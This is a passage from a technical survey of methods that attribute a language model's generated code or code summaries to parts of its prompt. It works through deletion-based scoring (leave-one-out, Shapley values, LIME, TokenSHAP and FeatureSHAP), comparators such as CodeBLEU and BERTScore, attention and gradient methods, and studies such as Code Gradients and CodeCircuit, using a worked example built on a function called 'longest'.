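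Jullum and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree when the groups are statistically independent and their effects add up, but say these conditions rarely hold in practice. In their simulations with ten numerical inputs, the approaches generally diverged as the inputs became more correlated. Non-linear interactions between groups caused large differences even without correlation. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) explains that interactions between only two inputs do not make the approaches differ, while those among three or more inputs from different groups can. The three occurrences of "longest" interact in this way. Jullum and colleagues recommend grouping first, because summed scores are generally not true Shapley values for the groups and take longer to compute.

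Vitale and colleagues compared FeatureSHAP, which groups tokens before scoring them, with TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores tokens one at a time. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into code prompts and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. When GPT-4.1-nano generated code, FeatureSHAP gave the inserted sentence 2.9% of the total score on average, while TokenSHAP gave the sentence's tokens 10.2% in total. This favours grouping first, but some of the gap may come from another difference between the methods. According to the researchers, TokenSHAP compares outputs by their words, while FeatureSHAP's comparator for code also uses syntax and data flow.

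The best segment size can also depend on the attribution method. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared sentences with single words as segments in 20 conversations, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attention-based methods generally found the sources of the model's output better with sentences, probably because attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and special tokens, and averaging over a sentence smooths out these spikes. Another method, AttnTrace, did better with words, finding a share of true sources 28 percentage points higher on one of the two benchmarks, but it needed far more runs of the model. The tests used ordinary conversations and simulated agent tasks, so the results may not carry over to code.

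The problem also affects explanations of predictions from tabular data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that replacing people's exact ages with age brackets can lower the rank of age in these explanations.

It is still unknown how much the scores for a code prompt depend on how it is divided, for example on where FeatureSHAP's prose splitter cuts a docstring. Vitale and colleagues accept that different divisions may produce different scores and call the best level of detail an open question, but their experiments did not score the same prompts under several divisions. Jullum and colleagues see no gold standard for grouping and suggest computing several explanations of the same prediction with different groups. A developer could feasibly do this for a prompt with only a handful of segments.

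## Scoring prompt segments by removing them and regenerating the output

The most direct way to find out whether a model used a sentence in its prompt is to delete the sentence and run the model again. This requires no access to the model's weights or probabilities, so it also works for commercial models that return only text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and keep its output as the original.
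2. Delete one or more segments and run the model on what remains. Repeat this with other deletions.
3. Use a comparator to measure how similar each new output is to the original.
4. Combine the similarities into one attribution score per segment.

Methods differ in which deletions they try, which comparator they use and how they combine the results.

### Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ segments in a prompt, and let $A$ be any subset of $N$. Let $v(A)$ be the similarity between the original output and the output the model generates from only the segments in $A$. A similarity of 1 means the outputs are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Under greedy decoding, a second run on the full prompt should reproduce the original output, so $v(N) = 1$.

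The leave-one-out score of segment $i$ is the similarity lost by deleting that segment alone:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

It takes one extra run of the model per segment. The Shapley value, the segment's average effect over all orders of adding the segments, comes from game theory and has a longer formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\bigr]$$

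The difference in brackets is what segment $i$ adds when the prompt already contains the segments in $A$. The fraction in front is the share of all segment orderings in which exactly the segments in $A$ come before $i$.

As an example, take the `longest` prompt without its tie rule. That leaves the signature (S), the summary sentence (D) and the rule for empty lists (C). Suppose the similarities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

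| Segments kept | none | S | D | C | S, D | S, C | D, C | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |

Deleting the signature leaves D and C, with a similarity of 0.7, so the signature's leave-one-out score is 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the summary sentence and 0.1 for the empty-list rule. For the Shapley values, there are six orders to average over:

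| Order | S adds | D adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, D, C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| S, C, D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D, S, C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D, C, S | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C, S, D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C, D, S | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.383 | 0.533 | 0.083 |

Both methods rank the segments in the same order here. The Shapley values add up to 1 because they always sum to the difference in score between the full prompt and the empty one. The leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.9. The signature and the summary sentence overlap, so the signature adds 0.5 on its own but only 0.3 when the other two segments are present, and leave-one-out measures just the 0.3.

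The empty-list rule matters even though it scores low with both methods. Without the rule, the model might write only `return max(strings, key=len)`. That line is the main part of the original function, so the similarity is still high, but the new function crashes on an empty list. Deleting the segment with the lowest score could therefore make the code fail a test.

### Segments that carry the same information

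Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ most when segments are redundant. Suppose a prompt has two segments, P and Q, and either one is enough for the model to reproduce its original output. Both get a leave-one-out score of 0, even though the model can't reproduce the output without at least one of them. Each segment's Shapley value is 0.5.

A Shapley value of 0.5 is ambiguous in its own way, however. Three quite different situations produce it:

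| Situation | P alone | Q alone | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either segment is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A developer who wants to shorten the prompt needs to know which situation applies, and can tell from the leave-one-out scores but not from the Shapley values. Reporting both is therefore useful, and it requires no extra runs because an exact Shapley calculation already includes every leave-one-out run.

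*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, argues that for some machine-learning models, even exactly computed SHAP scores, which are based on Shapley values, are misleading about which inputs have more influence.

### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. As Vitale and colleagues describe it, LIME repeatedly removes or alters random parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model, such as a linear equation, to the results. The model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

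With the eight similarities from the `longest` example, all weighted equally, the best-fitting equation is

$$\text{similarity} \approx 0.05 + 0.375\,S + 0.525\,D + 0.075\,C,$$

where each letter is 1 if the prompt contains the segment and 0 if it doesn't. The equation predicts 0.95 for the prompt with S and D, where the true value is 0.9. LIME usually gives more weight to versions of the prompt that are close to the original, which would change the coefficients slightly.

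SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for computing or approximating Shapley values. One of them, KernelSHAP, fits a linear equation as LIME does but weights the versions so that the coefficients approximate the Shapley values, or equal them if it uses every version. LIME and SHAP can therefore be very similar in practice, and in this example their scores differ by less than 0.01.

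Both methods were first used mostly on models that output a number, such as the probability that a review is positive. Generated text has to become a number before they can explain it. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the term "scalarizer" for any function that does this. A comparator is one kind of scalarizer. Another kind keeps the original output fixed and measures how probable it is given the altered prompt $x$:

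$$\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ are the tokens of the original output. This avoids regenerating the output, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. Probabilities for only the few most likely tokens may not be enough, because deleting part of the prompt can make some of the original tokens very improbable.

### Limiting the number of deletions

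Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed their framework, MExGen, for long inputs such as news articles. They keep the number of runs roughly proportional to the number of segments and offer two main ways of computing the scores.

L-SHAP is a local version of the Shapley calculation. To score a segment, it deletes the segment together with some of its neighbours and compares the result with deleting those neighbours alone. In the experiments, only the two segments on either side counted as neighbours, and at most three segments were missing at once. A prompt with eight segments has 256 possible versions, counting the full prompt. Only 93 of these have three or fewer segments missing, and L-SHAP needs only some of those 93. The reduction is much greater for longer inputs.

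C-LIME fits a linear equation but uses far fewer altered versions of the input than LIME. LIME uses thousands by default, regardless of input length, whereas C-LIME used ten per segment. C-LIME also usually removed no more than three segments at once. This keeps the altered prompts close to the original, so they are less likely to be fragments unlike anything in the model's training data.

L-SHAP's use of neighbours may suit articles better than code prompts. When L-SHAP scores a segment, the only other segments it deletes are those up to two places away. In a code prompt, the signature is at the top, but a worked example that reveals the same information may be at the bottom. If they are more than two places apart, neither score accounts for their redundancy. C-LIME can delete distant segments together, although with few samples it may rarely delete a particular pair.

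MExGen also works from coarse segments to fine ones. It first scores whole sentences, then divides the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and scores again, leaving the other sentences whole. The user can exclude parts of the prompt from scoring. For code summarisation, it would make sense to exclude the instruction "Summarise this function", since the model clearly needs it.

### TokenSHAP and a sampling ratio of zero

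*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) estimates Shapley values by running the model on a sample of shortened prompts and comparing each response with the original one. To compare two responses, it counts the words in each, gives rare words more weight (TF-IDF), and measures how similar the two sets of weighted counts are. A token's raw score is the average similarity for prompts that include the token minus the average for prompts that don't.

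The sampling ratio controls how many of the possible combinations the method tries. The method always tries the "essential" combinations, each with exactly one token missing, and at a sampling ratio of 0 it tries only those.

At that setting, the scores are leave-one-out scores in another form. Let $s_i$ be the similarity after deleting segment $i$, and let $\bar{s}$ be the average of these similarities. Only one of the $n$ shortened prompts lacks segment $i$, so the raw score is

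$$\frac{n\bar{s} - s_i}{n-1} - s_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(\bar{s} - s_i).$$

Since $\text{LOO}_i = 1 - s_i$, this is the segment's leave-one-out score minus the average leave-one-out score, multiplied by a constant. The scores therefore rank the segments in the same order as leave-one-out does, and they always add up to zero. In the `longest` example, the raw scores are 0 for the signature, 0.3 for the summary sentence and −0.3 for the empty-list rule. Deleting the rule makes the output less similar to the original, but the rule still gets a negative score because its effect is smaller than average.

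This matters for FeatureSHAP, which uses TokenSHAP's sampling approach on larger segments. Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to 0 for their experiments to save computation. FeatureSHAP tried about seven combinations for an average code-generation prompt and about five for a summarisation prompt, roughly one per segment. Such runs cannot reveal what happens when two segments are missing together, so no later calculation can recover the Shapley values from them. The method's name and its theory refer to Shapley values, but in this setting it has the same blind spot for redundancy as leave-one-out. (The description of the noise tests is less clear. There, the researchers excluded prompts with more than 12 segments to make exact Shapley values affordable, which would be unnecessary at a ratio of 0.)

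Higher ratios are supposed to add random combinations, but the algorithm in Horovicz and Goldshmidt's paper sets the number of combinations to the *smaller* of $n$ and the requested number, so it would never try more than the $n$ essential ones. This is probably a misprint, since their text and experiments describe additional samples. An adapted copy of the TokenSHAP code on Hugging Face does add random combinations at higher ratios and returns only the essential ones at a ratio of 0.

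This formula would not give exact Shapley values even if it were run over all combinations, because it weights every combination equally, while the Shapley formula gives more weight to very small and very large ones. In the `longest` example, using all eight combinations gives 0.375, 0.525 and 0.075, the same values as the equally weighted linear equation. Game theorists call these Banzhaf values. Their difference from the Shapley values is small here, and is a much less serious problem than skipping the combinations.

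Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested how closely different sampling ratios approximated the scores from a full calculation. Ratios of 0 and 0.1 gave similar results, and a ratio of 0.2 could add noise without much improving accuracy. The estimates were better at ratios of about 0.4 and above. For a prompt with eight segments, a ratio of 0.4 means about 102 runs. For 200 separate tokens, that ratio is impossible, because any fixed share of 2²⁰⁰ combinations is too many to run.

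For long prompts, it is more practical to sample a fixed number of orders. *Shapley Value Sampling* in Captum, an open-source explanation library, adds the input features one at a time in a random order and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this with new orders and averages each feature's changes. If the sample for the `longest` prompt contained only the orders S, D, C and C, D, S, the estimates would be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which are close to the exact values and still add up to 1. Each order for a 200-token prompt takes about 200 runs, so even 20 orders would take about 4,000.

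### From raw scores to percentages

FeatureSHAP shows developers percentages that add up to 100, and Vitale and colleagues describe TokenSHAP's scores as adding up to one. The last step of Horovicz and Goldshmidt's algorithm is to normalise the scores, but they give no formula. At a sampling ratio of 0, the scores add up to zero, so the software has to shift them before it can divide by their total.

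One simple option is to subtract the lowest score from every score and then divide by the new total. In the `longest` example, this turns 0, 0.3 and −0.3 into 33%, 67% and 0%. The adapted copy on Hugging Face also subtracts the lowest score, but then divides by the range, so the lowest segment gets 0 and the highest gets 1. If all the raw scores are equal, it gives every segment 0.5. The rescaled scores generally do not add up to one, so this part of the copy probably differs from the version that Vitale and colleagues used.

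Any method that subtracts the lowest score gives the least influential segment exactly 0%, however much the output changes without it. The percentages also don't show how large the original scores were. Leave-one-out scores of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.01 would become 33%, 67% and 0%, and so would scores of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. Yet deleting any one segment hardly changes the output in the first case and changes at least half of it in the second.

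Redundancy makes this worse. Suppose the signature and the summary sentence of `longest` were fully redundant and together accounted for 0.9 of the similarity, while the empty-list rule accounted for the other 0.1. The Shapley values would be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The leave-one-out scores would be 0, 0 and 0.1, which normalize to 0%, 0% and 100%, so a developer would think only the empty-list rule mattered.

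Vitale and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks for a summary of a method that creates a cloud computing instance. The method's declaration scores 45.53%, and the statement `operation_name = response["name"]` scores 0.00%. A developer might conclude that the summary would have been the same without that statement. To check, they would need the raw similarity after deleting the statement, which a tool could easily show next to the percentage.

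### Comparing two pieces of code

The scores also depend on the comparator. For generated code, FeatureSHAP uses CodeBLEU, which Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, developed to compare a model's code with a reference solution. In attribution, the original output takes the place of the reference. CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four measures:

- BLEU, a standard measure for machine translation, counts how many short sequences of tokens the two texts share and penalises outputs that are too short.
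- The weighted version of BLEU counts single tokens and gives programming keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens.
- The syntax match is the share of subtrees in the reference's syntax tree that also occur in the new code. It ignores names.
- The data-flow match is the share of links between variables, showing where each value comes from, that also occur in the new code.

In their worked examples, Ren and colleagues give each measure a weight of 0.25.

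The data-flow match can detect errors that the others miss. In one example, two functions meant to compute the mean of an array differ only in their last line, where one returns `y` and the other returns `x`. One function gives the wrong answer, but BLEU is 95 out of 100 and the syntax match is 100. The data flow differs because the returned value comes from a different variable.

CodeBLEU still penalizes code that behaves identically but looks different. In another example, only the name of a local variable changes. The syntax and data-flow matches are both 100, but the two BLEU measures fall, for an overall score of 88 (or 84, according to the figure's caption). The `max` and loop versions of `longest` would score far lower against each other, since they also differ in syntax and variables.

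CodeBLEU would also underrate the change from `>` to `>=` in the loop, which breaks the tie rule. The operator is a leaf of the syntax tree, and Ren and colleagues leave out the leaves. The data flow stays the same, so only the BLEU measures would reflect the change, as a difference of a few tokens.

Ren and colleagues found that CodeBLEU correlated better than BLEU with the ratings of ten programmers, who scored code from 1 to 5. This is evidence that CodeBLEU is a reasonable measure of quality when there is a reference solution. It is weaker evidence that CodeBLEU suits attribution, which needs a measure of how much the model's output changed, regardless of the original's quality.

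### Comparing two summaries

For code summaries, FeatureSHAP uses BERTScore. A language model first turns each token into a vector that represents its meaning in context. BERTScore then matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. A paraphrase can therefore get a high score even if it shares few words with the original. For example, "Finds the item with the most characters" should be reasonably close to "Returns the longest string".

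BERTScore can miss reversals in meaning because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and so tend to have similar vectors. If two summaries differed only in saying "longest" or "shortest", BERTScore would probably rate them as nearly identical. A code statement that determined which word the summary used could then get a low attribution score.

One of MExGen's alternatives, a model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, may handle this case better because it should detect that the two summaries contradict each other. MExGen can also represent each whole text as a single vector and compare the vectors, or measure how likely a separate model would be to produce the original output from the new one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the choice affects the ranking of segments, and that scores based on the explained model's own probabilities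 differ from the rest. They recommend using those probabilities when they are available.

Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that another comparator might give different scores. They did not test others because they would have had to repeat the whole procedure for each one. Testing others may take less work than that, because with greedy decoding the regenerated outputs do not depend on the comparator. Researchers could save the outputs once and apply each comparator to them.

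### Using tests as the comparator

Another way to compare the original and regenerated code is to run both. Vitale and colleagues reject a simple pass-or-fail result because both programs may fail, in which case the comparison shows no difference. Ren and colleagues object that running code requires a separate setup for each programming language, particular compilers and enough computing power.

The objection about double failures applies to a single verdict on the whole function. A researcher could instead run both functions on the same set of inputs and measure the fraction on which their outputs match. This works even if the original code is wrong, because it measures only whether the new code behaves differently. The fraction also lies between 0 and 1, as the scoring methods require.

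The result then depends heavily on the choice of inputs. If one input out of twenty is an empty list, deleting the empty-list rule from the `longest` prompt would lower the agreement by only 0.05, even less than the drop of 0.1 in the invented text similarities. Scoring each test separately avoids this problem. Suppose the code returns `None` for an empty list only if the prompt contains the empty-list rule and at least one of the other two segments. For that test alone, the rule has a Shapley value of 2/3, compared with 0.083 for the text of the function, and the signature and the summary sentence get 1/6 each.

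Test-based scores therefore answer the developer's question more specifically, but they need good tests, and a developer who has good tests already knows whether the function handles empty lists. The scores would be most useful after a test has failed, for finding which sentence of the prompt to rewrite. The generated code needs to run in an isolated environment, because some shortened prompts may produce code that deletes files or never stops.

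### Deleting a segment or replacing it

FeatureSHAP deletes segments, following the Shapley framework, in which a segment is either present or absent. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that deletion can leave unnatural prompts. The alternative is to replace the segment. MExGen can insert a mask token or text from a language model, and Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes replacing a token with a randomly sampled one. That article also notes that an attribution score is always relative to the baseline, which is whatever replaces the missing part.

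Replacing a code segment with a suitable alternative can avoid some of the damage that deleting it does. A researcher could rename the function `foo` instead of removing the whole signature, or replace the statement under an `if` with `pass`, which does nothing in Python, and the prompt would still contain valid code. For a model that repairs bugs, Vitale and colleagues suggest replacing the faulty statement with a minimal fix and observing how the model's patch changes.

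Replacing a segment can also measure something different from deleting it. Deleting the tie rule from the `longest` prompt may leave the code unchanged, for a score of zero, since `max` follows the rule anyway. Replacing "first" with "last" would probably make a capable model write different code, for a high score. Both scores are faithful, because the model would produce the same behaviour without the rule but does respond to the rule's content. A developer who wants to know whether the model responds to a requirement at all should therefore try changing it as well as deleting it.

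But replacements add information of their own. If a language model fills the gap left by the tie rule, it may reconstruct the original rule from the rest of the prompt, making the segment seem unimportant. The segment will seem very important if the model generates an unusual rule instead. Deletion at least gives every researcher the same altered prompt.

### Cost and longer prompts

Scoring a few large segments is cheaper than scoring every token even at a sampling ratio of 0, as Vitale and colleagues found when they measured both. For an average code-generation prompt, FeatureSHAP made about seven shortened versions and TokenSHAP about 142. Times and prices were as follows:

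| Task and model | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation, GPT-4.1-nano | 15 seconds, $0.002 | 51 seconds, $0.015 |
| Code generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 14 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Code summarisation, all four models | 1.5 to 3.4 seconds | 9 to 28 seconds |
| Code summarisation, GPT-4.1-nano | under $0.0002 | $0.005 |

For code generation, FeatureSHAP makes about 20 times fewer versions but is only about four times faster, probably partly because it must first call a language model to split the docstring and because CodeBLEU takes longer to compute than a comparison of word counts.

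These figures are for what is essentially leave-one-out. At about two seconds per run, testing all 256 combinations of eight segments one after another would take between eight and nine minutes, and testing the 4,096 combinations of 12 segments would take more than two hours. Running them in parallel would reduce the waiting time but not the price. Exact Shapley values for short prompts are therefore practical in research but too slow for a developer waiting in an editor. Deleting pairs of segments as well as single segments might be a good compromise. Eight segments have only 28 pairs, and deleting each pair would show which two segments can substitute for each other.

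Prompts that contain much of a software repository are harder to score. For a prompt with 40 files of 20 functions each, function-level leave-one-out takes 800 runs, each on a very long input. MExGen starts with coarse segments, so it would take 40 runs for the files and another 60 for the functions in the three highest-scoring files. But if two files contain the same information, both may score zero in the first round, and their functions would never be scored.

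Deletion is harder to apply to coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Deleting one sentence from the task might change the agent's first command and thus everything that follows, so each deletion would require a new session on a fresh copy of the repository. Small random differences could also grow over the session until they hide the effect of the deletion. Keeping the session fixed up to a certain step and regenerating only the next action would take less compute. But by that step the agent may have restated the task in its own notes, and deleting the original sentence would then have little effect. The experiments with FeatureSHAP cover only single Python functions, and those with MExGen cover news articles and short passages for question answering, so neither shows how well deletion works on long agent sessions.

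## Scoring tokens from attention, gradients and prediction probabilities

Deletion needs only a model's text output, but it requires running the model again at least once for each segment. Researchers who have the model's weights can instead use numbers the model computes while it writes, such as its attention weights, the gradients of its predictions and the exact probability of each token. These methods don't work on models like GPT-4, whose developer keeps the weights private. They also score single tokens, so an analyst who wants scores for segments has to combine the token scores.

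### Attention weights

Almost all current code models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which update a token's vector with information from earlier positions. When a head updates position $i$, it gives position $j$ the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}.$$

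The head computes $q_i$ from the vector at position $i$ and $k_j$ from the vector at position $j$. Both $q_i$ and $k_j$ have length $d$. The weights add up to 1 and set the proportions in which the head mixes information from the earlier positions. For example, just before the model writes `None` in the `longest` function, one head might put most of its weight on the word "None" in the docstring.

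These weights are convenient as attribution scores because the model already computes them, but they are hard to interpret. Each head in each layer has its own set, so CodeGen-2.7B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, produces 1,024 sets for each token it writes. In the deeper layers, the vectors also contain information from other positions. A large weight on the quotation marks that close the docstring may mean that the model is using the sentence about empty lists, if earlier layers copied that sentence's content there.

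Researchers have not agreed on how to combine attention weights. Kou and colleagues added up the weights from the heads in each layer, then tried using the first layer, the last layer and the sum of all layers. For each choice, they totalled the weights either while the model processed the description or while it generated the code. The total from processing the description probably favours early words, because more later positions can give them weight.

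These choices change the answer a great deal. The table uses the reading totals and shows how well the five highest-scoring words matched the words that programmers marked. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of the five that programmers marked with the share of all marked words that appear in the five.

| Model | First layer | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 9.0% | 28.6% | 16.8% |
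| CodeParrot-1.5B | 30.3% | 51.7% | 36.1% |
| PolyCoder-2.7B | 36.4% | 20.3% | 24.4% |

The same model and prompts give different top words depending on the layer, and no layer matches programmers best for all three models. A better match with programmers, however, does not make a score more faithful.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change after a very small change in the input. A word can't change by a small amount, so these methods use the token's embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the model. Let $F(X)$ be the quantity to explain, such as the probability of `None`, and let $x_i$ be the embedding of input token $i$. The saliency score is

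$$s_i = \frac{\partial F(X)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This is a vector with one number for each dimension of the embedding, so the analyst has to reduce it to a single score, for instance by taking its length. Input-times-gradient multiplies it by the embedding instead:

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(X)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The result is a single number, possibly negative, that gives a linear estimate of how much $F$ would fall if the embedding of token $i$ became all zeros. One backward pass gives the gradients for all input tokens, so a longer prompt does not need extra runs as it does with deletion. Explaining a whole function still takes one backward pass per generated token, unless the analyst first sums the tokens' log probabilities.

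Redundant segments cause the same problem for gradient scores as for leave-one-out scores. Take two segments, P and Q, and let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when they are present and 0 when they are absent. If either segment is enough to produce the output, the output can be modeled simply as $F = a + b - ab$. The gradient for P is $1 - b$, which is zero when Q is present, so when both segments are present, both score 0. If both segments are required, $F = ab$ and each scores 1. Leave-one-out gives the same scores in both cases.

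Integrated Gradients, the method Nguyen used, gives each segment 0.5 in both cases. It therefore detects redundant segments but has the same ambiguity as the Shapley value.

Kou and colleagues tried saliency and input-times-gradient on five open models, and the two methods' F1 scores for the top five words differed by at most about four points. Switching from the first attention layer to the last changed the score by up to 21 points, so by this measure the choice of gradient formula matters much less than the choice of attention layer.

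### Whether attention explains a prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) started a long dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions with *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both ideas on BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions. Their networks classified texts or answered questions about them, and each had a single attention layer just before the output.

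The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures. On film reviews, their rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On newsgroup posts, both correlations were around 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other noticeably better.

Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. On the film reviews, its attention weights correlated with gradients at about 0.65. The mismatch in BiLSTMs is therefore probably due in part to information moving between words before attention is applied. This is discouraging for using attention to explain transformers, where information moves between words in every layer.

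To test the second idea, Jain and Wallace searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. In one negative film review, the network gave a large weight to "waste", which looks like a sensible explanation, but another set of weights that highlighted "was" produced the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights on this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

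Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights by hand, separately for each text, into a network trained with its own. This does not show that any trained network would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

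They then trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. This worked to some extent, but the new weights differed less from the originals than the hand-inserted ones had. To compare the original and alternative weights, they gave each set to a simple network that processes every word in isolation. On film reviews, the network's F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words and 0.700 with the alternatives. The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter. On one set of medical records, however, the alternatives did as well as the originals.

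Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that some of the original test cases were unsuitable. On two collections of news texts, networks with equal weights for all words did almost as well as networks with learned attention. If a task doesn't require learned attention, the attention weights on that task provide little evidence about whether attention can explain predictions.

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) drew a less favourable conclusion from the same experiments. They argued that attention is not always a faithful explanation, because Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained networks with alternative weights. In their title, Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should use attention as an explanation when saliency methods are available.

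In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied whether attention-based explanations increased people's trust in a model and reliance on it, using tasks where attention correlates well with other importance measures. They concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation even in those tasks. Because they studied usefulness, their results cannot establish whether attention is faithful.

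Both sides of the debate over whether attention explains a model's output ran their main experiments on BiLSTMs, so their results don't transfer directly to a transformer that writes code. The case for attention seems harder to transfer because it rests on networks in which one set of attention weights directly determines what reaches the output, while CodeGen-2.7B has 1,024 sets and also moves information along other routes. Attention scores for code are best treated as guesses to check by deleting the text they highlight.

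### Tracing code back to requirements

A developer might care less about the scores themselves than about whether the model overlooked something in the request. North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, in *Code Gradients*, tried to find overlooked requirements from gradients, without running or reading the generated code. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Split the docstring by hand into separate requirements.
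2. Have the model write the function, and compute the size of the gradient for every pair of input and output tokens. (They used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input.)
3. Keep each input token's largest value across all output tokens.
4. Combine these values within each requirement, using either the average or the maximum.
5. Ask the model to rewrite the function, paying closer attention to the requirement with the lowest score.

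In one example, CodeLlama had to write a function that generates a six-character string with at least one number and a repeated character. The first version did not check for a number. The requirement about numbers had the lowest score, and the rewritten version included the check.

North and colleagues then ran the procedure on HumanEval. For comparison, they also asked the models to pay attention to a requirement chosen at random. The table shows the share of problems solved, with the maximum as the way of combining scores:

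| Model | First attempt | Lowest-gradient requirement | Random requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-1B | 3.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| WizardCoder-3B | 13.4% | 15.9% | 14.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 42.7% | 43.9% | 39.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 43.3% | 43.9% | 43.3% |

The differences are small. The gain of 1.2 points for CodeLlama-7B amounts to two of HumanEval's 164 problems. For that model, the gradient-based choice repaired five faulty solutions and broke three correct ones, while the random choice repaired eight and broke 13. The gradient-based choice did better than the random one only because it broke fewer correct solutions. If it picked out the overlooked requirement, one would expect more repairs.

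When North and colleagues asked CodeLlama-7B to rewrite only the solutions that had failed their tests, random choice did slightly better than gradients (47.6% against 47.0%). They stress that such experiments need a random baseline, because asking a model to try again can help by itself.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. One correct function took the first $k$ elements of a list and summed the ones no greater than 100. When instructed to focus on "the first $k$ elements", the model rewrote the function to start the running total at the sum of all $k$ elements instead of at zero.

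These pass rates test the idea only indirectly. A more direct test would mark which requirement each faulty function violates and count how often that requirement has the lowest gradient. Even then, a low gradient would not necessarily mean a violation, as the tie rule in the `longest` prompt showed. Taking the maximum also favours long requirements, because they have more tokens that could have a large gradient by chance.

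### Following features inside the model

Attribution graphs also trace the steps between input and output. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built them for Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model. Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a block that processes each token's vector separately. *CodeCircuit* replaced these blocks with transcoders, which approximate a block's output using a small number of active features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a pattern that a person can recognise. The graph connects input tokens, features and possible next tokens, and each connection has a number for how much its start contributes to its end. Error nodes account for what the transcoders fail to reproduce.

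Because the calculation holds the attention weights fixed, a graph can show what information passed through the attention heads, but not why the heads attended to the positions it came from.

He and colleagues drew a graph for each line of generated code and summarised the graph's shape in numbers, such as the count of features and the density of connections. They used these numbers to train a classifier to predict whether the line was correct, not to score parts of the prompt. Given one wrong line and one correct line, the classifier rated the wrong one as more suspicious 80% of the time in Python, 72% in C++ and 68% in Java. Guessing would give 50%, and in Python, measures based on the model's output probabilities did only slightly better than guessing.

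The classifier did not transfer well between languages. On Python, it scored 55% after training on Java and 53% after training on C++. The labels are also a weakness because they came from GPT-4o, not from tests. GPT-4o was told to mark the first line that violated the task, and every line after it, as wrong. Later lines are thus more likely to be labeled wrong, and their graphs probably differ anyway because more text comes before them, so the classifier may have partly learned a line's position in the function.

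The experiment closest to an explanation involves a binary search in which the model had written `high = mid`, which can make the loop run forever. When He and colleagues switched off one feature, the model wrote the correct `high = mid - 1`. This is good evidence that the feature affected that line, but it is the only case they present in detail. The method also takes a lot of compute, and they skipped prompts longer than 550 characters.

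### Building a rationale one token at a time

CodeQ, the method of Khati and colleagues, uses only the model's predicted probabilities to find the rationale for each generated token. Trying every possible set of earlier tokens would take far too long, so CodeQ uses a greedy search. It starts with no tokens, tries each earlier token in turn, and keeps the one that makes the original prediction most probable. It then repeats this with the remaining tokens until the chosen ones are enough to preserve the prediction. If $r^{(k)}$ is the set after $k$ rounds and $w_t$ is the token to explain, the next round gives

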